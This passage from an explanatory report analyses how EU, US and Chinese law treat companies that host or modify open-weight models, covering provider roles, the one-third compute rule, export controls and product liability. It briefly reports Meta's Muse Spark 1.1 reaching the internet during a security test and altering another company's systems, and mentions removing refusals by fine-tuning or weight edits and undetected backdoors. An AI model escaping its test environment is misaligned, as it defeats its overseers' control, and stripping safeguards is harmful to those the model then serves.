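A licence offers almost no protection against anonymous users. By 2 September, eight days after the release, noze counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3, and the model card *GLM-5.3* later showed 410,074 in a month. One person can download the model more than once, but Z.ai still has no practical way to trace so many copies. It can ask Hugging Face to remove an upload that breaks the licence, but it can't delete the files people already have. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged at the announcement that it couldn't control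 how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

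## What current law requires of hosts

Statutes apply to every company within their scope, whether or not it needs the developer's permission to use the model. Most AI laws put their main duties on the company that trained the model, so a host that runs GLM-5.3 unchanged has few AI-specific duties in the European Union or the United States. It takes on more if it retrains the model heavily, uses it for decisions such as hiring, or offers it to the public in China. Older laws on data protection and network security also apply to many hosts, whatever they run.

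### Provider, deployer and downstream modifier

The EU AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. Kimi K3 is a model, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. One company can therefore be responsible for the model and another for the system.

The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A model is placed on the market when it is first made available there, which the European Commission says can be through a download, a cloud service or a programming interface. Z.ai became the provider of GLM-5.3 when it uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that storing a developer's upload doesn't transfer the role, so Hugging Face didn't become the provider. A cloud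 company that later serves the same file isn't the model's provider either, because the model was already on the market.

A company that builds a product on the model can be the provider of a system. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a company that sells a customer-facing chatbot under its own brand using someone else's model. The company is the provider of the chatbot, and the developer remains the provider of the model even if the company modestly fine-tunes it.

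A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes, such as an employer whose recruiters use a CV-sorting tool. An organization that hosts a model for its own staff is usually a deployer, and it may also be the provider of the system it built around the model. A downstream modifier, which changes another company's general-purpose model, becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is large.

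A managed endpoint is harder to classify. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, and found no consistent boundary between a model and a system. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs. By that definition, an endpoint with an interface and filters looks like a system, and the host may be its provider. If the endpoint is only a way of delivering the model, the host is not a system provider.

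The answer makes little difference for many services, because the Act sets no obligations for what the European Commission calls minimal-risk systems. It matters more for chatbots, image generators and tools that help decide who gets a job.

Andrš warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the Act may cover models that nobody has released publicly. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that retrained a model heavily enough could therefore become the provider of the new version without selling it, for example by using it to decide on loans. The Commission's position doesn't make a bank the provider of an unmodified GLM-5.3.

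A model card is a poor guide to these roles. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched millions of records on Hugging Face and found only about 1,500 that mentioned the Act. The model cards among them mostly claimed compliance or stated who was responsible, and some assigned responsibility to downstream users. A model card can't make a downstream user the provider, because the role depends on what each company did.

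### When the developer excludes the EU

A company that builds a model into its own system can become the model's provider without changing the weights. Suppose a developer publishes a model under terms that forbid its distribution and use in the EU, and another company builds a customer-service assistant on the model and sells the assistant in Germany. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the second company is the provider of both the model and the assistant.

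The developer's exclusion of the EU market must be clear and unequivocal, and it must cover building the model into systems meant for the EU. A developer that released the model outside Europe without mentioning the EU would still be the provider once a system containing the model was sold in the EU. The rule ensures that someone is responsible for every model that enters the EU market.

The integrator would struggle to meet a provider's duties. For example, it would have to publish a summary of training data it may never have seen. It would probably also be breaking the developer's licence, so a host should check the licence for excluded territories before offering a model in Europe. GLM-5.3's licence excludes no territories, because it adds only the security review to the MIT wording.

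### The open-source exemption

Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give documentation to companies that build on the model. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from these requirements if it also publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

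The exemption leaves hosts with less information. A company that builds on a small open model has no right under the Act to the documentation that a closed model's developer would owe it. The company has to rely on whatever the open model's developer chose to put in the model card.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, provided its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The developer of a model with systemic risk must provide the full documentation, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. If the developer breaks these rules, a company building on the model can complain to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces them.

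Many licences that people call open source also fail the Commission's test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits use based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, so it almost certainly fails. Moonshot would then have to provide documentation to companies that build on Kimi K3, even if the model posed no systemic risk.

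GLM-5.3 is a closer case because the guidelines allow safety terms that are proportionate to the risk and don't unfairly single out categories of user. Z.ai could defend its security review on that ground, though the revenue threshold weakens the argument. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence, so it should easily meet the guidelines.

### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier becomes a provider if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because this is hard to judge, the Commission suggests a numerical indicator: whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. A common approximation for the computing used in training is:

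training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Suppose a host fine-tunes a model with 40 billion active parameters, about as many as GLM-5.3 has, on 1 billion tokens. The job takes 6 × 40 billion × 1 billion, or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. If the developer trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, it used about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²⁴. The host has used one ten-thousandth of the threshold and would have to train on more than 10 trillion tokens to cross it.

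If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose 10²³ because developers use roughly that many operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

| Original model, if its training compute is unknown | Threshold for the modifier | Tokens needed with 40 billion active parameters |
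|---|---|---|
| General-purpose with systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | About 14 trillion |
| Other general-purpose | About 3.3 × 10²² operations | About 140 billion |

A host that doesn't know how the developer trained a model may not know which row applies. A model with GLM-5.3's 39 billion active parameters passes 10²⁵ operations after training on about 43 trillion tokens, but the Commission could designate the model below that figure. The lower threshold is the cautious choice, and it still leaves most customers plenty of room, since the 1-billion-token job uses only 0.7% of it.

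### What a compute test misses

The amount of computing used to change a model is a poor indicator of whether the change has removed its safeguards. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, about 1,600 harmless examples were enough to badly weaken several models' refusals. If each example had 1,000 tokens, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on them once would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower threshold in the table is nearly 90,000 times that. Some tools remove refusals by editing the weights directly, with almost no training.

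Compute can also understate gains in ability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use tools. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

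Merging two models by averaging their weights takes little computing, but under the guidelines, the merged model's estimated total includes the computing that went into both. The guidelines don't clearly state whether that computing also counts toward the one-third rule. A host that merges large models should therefore get legal advice even if it has done no training of its own.

The Commission set a high threshold because it reasoned that a modification that uses a lot of computing probably changes the model's behaviour and uses a lot of new data, which justifies new documentation. It set the threshold relative to the original model because the same fine-tuning job takes more computing on a larger model, and it didn't want to treat large and small models differently. It also wanted most companies to be able to adapt models without taking on a developer's legal obligations. It expected few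 modifications to cross the threshold at first, but more to do so as companies used more computing.

These are good reasons to leave a retailer's customer-service model alone, but they are much weaker for a company that deliberately removes refusals from a frontier model, which may increase the risk while using very little compute. The Commission could argue that the one-third threshold is only an indicator, and that such a change significantly alters systemic risk despite falling far below it. But the Commission's own FAQ describes the threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, so a company could reasonably have relied on it.

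### Who counts as the modifier, and what follows

In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the examples and the host runs the training. Under the guidelines, who counts as the modifier is assessed case by case, and control of the weights is an important factor. The host normally has that control, so it can't assume that the customer would be the provider. A 2026 FAQ from the AI Office takes a similar approach. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, duties may shift depending on how extensive the change is and who has operational control over the result. A contract should state who will keep the compute records and who will prepare any documentation.

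A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, including the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the new version does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models. It must notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and secure the machines that hold it. It could use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies.

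The Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, and as of May 2026 its page for them listed no later version. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for the guidance on general-purpose models but describes no change to the one-third rule. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

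Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to CADE, the office had previously relied on technical discussions with companies and expected to use its formal powers when those failed. For models placed on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

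These powers are aimed at providers. The Commission could order Z.ai to withdraw a model, but Z.ai can't remove copies from other companies' machines. A host would be wise to stop offering a withdrawn model in the EU, though the guidelines don't explain what its legal position would be if it continued.

### High-risk uses and the duty to keep logs

The Act's main log-keeping duty depends on what an organization uses the system for, not on where the model came from. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An employer that ranks applicants with its own copy of Mistral Large 4 has the same duties as one that uses a closed model.

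Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These logs record events in the system's operation and need not contain the full text of every request. The employer could therefore use a managed endpoint with zero data retention and still keep the required logs in its own software. It shouldn't rely on the host's records, which may last only 30 days or not exist.

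The EU has postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026. According to Mayer Brown, the rules for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model could be such a change, so an employer that upgrades from one open model to another should check whether the rules then apply.

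A host can also become responsible for a high-risk system through its marketing. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 treats a system with many possible uses as intended for high-risk ones if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses. A company selling a general assistant built on Kimi K3 should therefore state clearly if it doesn't want customers to use it for hiring or credit decisions. A customer that does so anyway may then become the provider of a high-risk system.

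### Duties that already apply to systems

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited placing an AI system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent it from generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers images, video and audio. It also forbids deployers to use a system to generate such material. This matters most to hosts of open image and video models, because a company that builds a service on such a model can't leave filtering to its customers.

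Chatbot providers must also make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output so that software can detect it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking. These transparency rules do little to stop an attacker, but a host that turns an open model into a public chatbot has to follow them.

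### Older security laws

For a company that only serves an unmodified model, the most important security duties in Europe come from outside the AI Act. The EU's NIS 2 Directive generally covers cloud and data-centre companies of medium size or larger. National laws that implement it require these companies to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents. Fireworks' second breach is an example of supplier risk, since it began at an outside cloud company.

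The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when requests, logs or training examples contain personal data. It requires companies to protect that data with security appropriate to the risk and to report certain breaches. A host that handles the data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach, and the customer then decides whether to notify the regulator and the people affected. The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep personal data, so a host can't cite security as a reason to store every request forever.

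Williams and colleagues also mention the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for makers of products with digital elements. It could apply to a company that sells software or a device containing an open model. American hosts have comparable duties when a breach exposes certain personal information, because every US state requires companies to notify the people affected.

### United States: duties follow training

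The main American laws on frontier models are state laws, and they regulate companies that train models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This definition excludes a host that has trained no models.

Fine-tuning counts toward the computing threshold, but the host would have to use that much computing itself. The 1-billion-token job described earlier uses less than one 400,000th of the threshold. SB 53 requires only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. A large cloud company may meet both conditions because of a model it trained, but its framework has to cover only its own frontier models, not the open models it downloaded.

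New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same $500 million revenue threshold. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time and will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Both laws target companies that develop frontier models, so a host that only serves a downloaded model should not fall within their scope.

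These laws therefore leave a gap when the developer is abroad. An American company can serve a Chinese model to thousands of customers without having to meet any of these framework, reporting or audit requirements. Even if the law covers the Chinese developer, a state regulator may find it hard to enforce it against a company with no American business.

### Chips and customer checks

Federal export rules affect hosts more directly. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Previously, Chinese companies could avoid limits on buying these chips by renting them abroad.

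Whether the rule applies depends on who uses the computing power. Serving Kimi K3 to American customers shouldn't trigger it merely because a Chinese company trained the model, but renting the same chips to a Chinese company could, even if that company runs an American model. A compute company has to know which of its customers are Chinese, so it may have to trace a foreign subsidiary to its parent company. This requires some of the same work as a know-your-customer (KYC) check, but the company doesn't have to monitor what customers ask a model.

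In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a general know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies. It would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trains a large AI model with potential for malicious use. The department had not made the rule final by mid-2025, so it was not binding, and one of the executive orders behind it is no longer in force. Sanctions law already forbids American companies to serve certain listed people and organizations.

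### Chinese models and the federal review

Proposals in Washington to restrict Chinese open models have so far had less effect than the chip rules. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy describes a campaign against these proposals led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. American hosts have since added GLM-5.3 to their catalogues.

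The Trump administration also runs a voluntary safety review for frontier models. MacCarthy considers it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate faces the threat of export controls or other action. Little about the review is public, but MacCarthy reports that it "apparently excludes open weight models". If so, neither Z.ai nor an American host has to wait for the review before offering GLM-5.3.

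MacCarthy wants the review to include open models and gives Meta as an example. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing a model's weights is no reason to exempt it from testing for the same problem.

Critics argue that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy and Gomes both answer that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models. That answer is incomplete, since only a closed model's developer can then withdraw access. A review could still be useful if it tested the model after malicious fine-tuning, but few developers report running such tests.

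Hosts would have to enforce any ban on a model that failed the review. MacCarthy argues that most people would need a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud company to use the model, and that American law can reach both. As with customer checks, this argument is more convincing for Kimi K3 than for a model that fits on one server. A ban would do little about foreign hosts, so MacCarthy also proposes cooperation with China.

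### China regulates the public service

China's rules put more duties on the host. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to organizations and individuals that use generative AI to offer services to the public in mainland China, expressly including services offered through an API. A company that downloads someone else's model and offers it to the public is therefore a provider under these rules, though it would not be the model's provider in the EU.

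The provider is responsible for the content its service generates. It must:

- sign an agreement with users that sets out each side's rights and duties
- protect users' requests and usage records, and collect no more personal information than it needs
- stop and remove illegal content, correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities
- warn, restrict or suspend users who break the law, keep records, and report them
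- run a system for handling complaints

A service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These rules serve political control as well as safety, because illegal content includes material the government considers a threat to state power or national unity. The measures don't apply to an organization that uses generative AI only internally.

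Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case that divided responsibility in a similar way. The court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added drew out the obscene responses. A host that writes its own instructions for a model or changes its filters could face the same argument.

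### Options for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues describe three approaches that governments could take, alone or in combination, to companies that modify other companies' models. They wrote before the EU adopted the one-third rule and focused on Europe and the United Kingdom.

| Approach | Possible duties | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers directly | Register, test the new model, add safeguards, report incidents | The regulator can act against a dangerous change | Thousands of small companies may face rules they can't afford or understand |
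| Regulate the original developer | Test likely modifications, vet customers, restrict fine-tuning | Few companies to supervise, most of them with money and expertise | Many of these duties are impractical once the weights are public |
| Add no new regulation | Follow voluntary guidance and existing liability law | No new regulator or licence needed | Careless companies may ignore the guidance, and courts act only after harm |

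Regulating only the original developer could also create a loophole. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer might set up a subsidiary to make modifications that the developer itself is not allowed to make. Strict rules, however, could push developers to ban useful modifications or monitor customers too closely.

Under one proposal, governments would publish voluntary guidance now and require developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. They would regulate modifiers only if these measures proved insufficient. The duties would apply to anyone who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had another reason to think the change created unacceptable risk. That person would have to register the modification and show either that it did not raise the risk too far or that new safeguards had reduced the risk.

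This test would cover a company that deliberately strips GLM-5.3's refusals, however little computing it used, but would not cover most ordinary fine-tuning. It could miss accidental damage, because a company that never tests its fine-tuned model may not know that the safeguards have weakened. It might even discourage testing, since a bad result would bring new duties. A government could fix this by requiring a short check of the safeguards before and after fine-tuning for the most capable models, which a fine-tuning service could run for all its customers.

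The proposal covers companies that change a model, and Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of repositories and hosting companies to future research. The proposal would place no new duties on a company that runs a managed endpoint serving an unmodified frontier model to anyone with a payment card.

### Binding duties by type of host

The table shows the main duties in force or already scheduled in December 2026. It leaves out licences, contracts and voluntary guidance.

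| Host | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| File repository | Data-protection law for its users' data. Not the provider of models that others upload | Breach notification and sanctions law. Outside the state frontier laws if it trains nothing | Outside the 2023 measures unless it also runs models for the public |
| Compute rental | NIS 2 security and incident reporting, if large enough. Data-protection law | Chip licences for significant supply to Chinese companies. Sanctions law | The customer offering the public service is normally the provider |
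| Managed endpoint | As for compute rental, plus transparency rules and the ban on sexual deepfakes if it provides a covered system | As for compute rental. Breach notification | Full provider duties if the service is open to the public |
| Fine-tuning service | As for a managed endpoint, plus model-provider duties if it is the modifier and the change is large enough | As for a managed endpoint. SB 53 only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations | Full provider duties if it serves the result to the public |
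| Self-hosting | Data-protection law. For high-risk uses, deployer duties including six months of logs, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Breach notification. Outside the state frontier laws if it trains nothing | Outside the 2023 measures if use is only internal |

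## Who is liable when a modified model causes harm

A regulator can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the fine goes to the state. Anyone harmed by a modified model must bring their own claim against the developer, the company that changed the model, the host or the user. The law on such claims is mostly untested. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that there is no precedent on whether it is negligent to release a frontier open-weight model that later enables a large attack.

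### Fines, contracts, negligence and product liability

| Route | Who brings it | What they must prove | Must the defendant have been careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fine | A regulator | The company broke a rule that applied to it | Depends on the rule |
| Contract claim | A customer or supplier | The company broke a promise, which caused a loss | Usually not |
| Negligence | Anyone who suffered harm | A duty of care, a failure to meet it, and a resulting loss that the law compensates | Yes |
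| EU product liability | A person, not a company | A defective product, damage, and a link between them | No |

One incident can lead to claims for breach of contract, negligence and product liability, as well as regulatory action. Suppose a host promises a customer a working filter, then switches it off, and the model's output injures a stranger. The customer can sue over the broken promise. The stranger has no contract with the host, so they would have to sue for negligence or product liability, and the disclaimers in the host's terms don't bind them. A regulator may also act if the host broke a statute. The EU AI Act's largest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy*).

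Each European country has its own negligence law. The European Commission proposed common rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That leaves product liability as the main area of liability that EU law harmonizes.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

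GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 all came out before that date. A 1985 directive still governs products already on the market, and it left unclear whether software was a product. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one. If a company launches a substantially modified GLM-5.3 in January, the new rules apply to that version even if they don't apply to Z.ai's original.

The new directive expressly covers software. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, include AI systems, whether customers install them or use them through the cloud. A company that runs a managed endpoint therefore can't avoid the rules just by calling its product a service. It is less clear whether the directive covers a bare file of weights. The recitals exclude information, such as the mere source code of software, and a developer could argue that weights are only information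 until someone runs them. The directive doesn't mention weights, and no court has applied it to them.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work; and the loss of personal data such as family photos. The directive gives no claim to a company whose files are destroyed in a ransomware attack, or to a person who has only lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. The directive wouldn't help those customers, although a contract or another law might.

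### Free models and commercial suppliers

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face should qualify. If a company builds that model into a commercial product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects.

A commercial developer can't rely on the exemption merely because it charges nothing, since the directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge. Z.ai publishes weights for free but sells access to its models, so a court might well treat the release as commercial. Even if it didn't, GLM-5.3's licence may not qualify as free and open-source. The recitals describe such licences as letting anyone run and change the software, but Z.ai requires some companies to pass a security review first.

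### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the new version. If product-safety law already defines a substantial modification for that product, the definition applies. Otherwise, the change must meet two conditions:

- it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee
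- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk

This second test doesn't depend on how much computing a modification used, so it can cover changes far too small to meet the AI Act's one-third threshold. Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk, but under the first condition, the original developer's care could oddly give the modifier a defence. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against malicious fine-tuning before release, so it had foreseen that change. A company that stripped the model's refusals could argue that the modification therefore wasn't substantial.

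Changes that others make to an open model may not be "outside the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control over changes that it authorizes or consents to, and the MIT licence expressly permits anyone to modify the model. If a court treated that permission as authorization, the developer could remain liable for dangerous changes made by strangers. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. This helps developers somewhat, but a licence that grants permission does more than fail to forbid. Until a court rules, neither developers nor modifiers can be sure of their liability.

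A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its change didn't affect. This is harder to prove for a model than for a car with new brakes, because full fine-tuning can change nearly every weight. The modifier's best evidence would be a test showing that the original model gives the same dangerous answer.

### The host's place in the supply chain

A host that sells a model service under its own brand may count as the service's manufacturer even if it never modifies the weights. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer that brings the product to the EU market is also liable. A host of a Chinese model could be the importer, unless the developer has already put the model on the EU market by uploading it.

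In that case, the host might be a distributor, which carries a narrower risk. A victim who can't identify a liable company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one, or to name the distributor that supplied the model. A distributor that can't answer within a month becomes liable itself. The liable company must be established in the EU, so naming a developer in Beijing isn't enough. A host should therefore find out whether a model's developer has a representative in the EU before offering the model there.

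If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. That company can then try to recover a share from the others. Contracts between the companies can divide the cost but can't limit what the victim receives. An outsider's contribution to the harm, such as exploiting a security flaw, doesn't reduce the companies' liability.

### How the burden of proof can shift

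The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be nearly impossible if it required explaining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the directive eases the burden of proof in several ways.

A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Lacking a legally required logging function counts as not meeting a safety requirement.

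If the case is too complex for the claimant to prove in the usual way even after disclosure, they need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. The defendant can challenge any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

Manufacturers have a defence if the most advanced knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect. A host that counted as the manufacturer of a backdoored model might raise this defence, since no scanner reliably finds every backdoor. But the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the host knew, so it would probably fail if comparing the file with its original would have exposed the tampering.

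### Many countries are late

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

Germany has since passed its law, according to a press release (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) issued the week of the Bundestag vote, which was scheduled for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The German rules will cover apps, software and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is likely to miss the deadline because its government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky,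 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Victims can lose their claim if their country is late in writing the directive into national law. A person normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so these victims may have to rely on the old product liability law, though judges must read it in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to disallow the defence for undiscoverable defects. The Finnish and Swedish proposals also use less demanding wording for the help claimants get in complex cases, which may conflict with the directive.

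### Negligence and foreseeability in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so victims mostly rely on state negligence and product liability law. In a negligence case, courts consider whether the harm was foreseeable when deciding both whether the defendant should have taken a precaution and whether the failure to take it is closely enough connected to the harm.

A host's exposure to liability grows with what it knows or should know. Published research shows that fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a professional fine-tuning service would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this. A court could also treat voluntary guidance, such as the Microsoft and NVIDIA white paper, as evidence of what a reasonable host does. Following common practice isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals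 court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though few owners supplied them.

Some American judges compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a safety test costs $200 per fine-tuned model, and an untested model has a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a $5 million injury, for an expected loss of $500. If the test would prevent half of these injuries, it would save $250 on average, so skipping it looks careless. At a chance of one in 100,000, the test would save only $25, and skipping it would look reasonable. Nobody knows the real probability, so each side in a lawsuit would bring an expert to argue for a different figure.

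A claim against the host is harder to win when someone else used the model to commit a deliberate crime. Courts often treat a third party's crime as the real cause of the harm unless the defendant should have foreseen it. A host that had already received reports that someone was using an account to write malware would have trouble arguing that the next attack was unforeseeable.

In the closest American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide. Her defendants included the chatbot's maker and Google, which she alleged had supplied the chatbot's model as a component. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against both companies to proceed. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling on how to divide responsibility.

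### Does internet immunity cover a model's answers?

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum when a user posts something libelous. It doesn't cover information that the service helped create.

A file repository has the strongest case for immunity under Section 230 because its users upload the models. A managed endpoint has a weaker case because the host's own machines generate the answers. Those answers usually contain wording that no user provided, which weakens the host's argument that it is a neutral tool because the customer wrote the prompt, supplied the training data and chose the model. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it shouldn't protect generative AI.

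No American appeals court appears to have settled whether Section 230 protects a host when a modified model causes harm. Even if it does, a claimant might avoid it by suing over the host's own conduct, such as releasing a fine-tuned model without testing it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a similar claim over an app feature whose design allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. A host would therefore be unwise to treat Section 230 as a substitute for safeguards.

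### American bills and the history of SB 1047

Congress is considering several proposals that would change who can sue whom:

- The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. A company that deployed another company's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. An enterprise that runs an agent on an open model could be an operator.
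- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described it in October as draft legislation.
- Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

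Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have gone further by making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model.

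An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor any derivatives, including other people's modifications, created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Responsibility would have moved to the modifier only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

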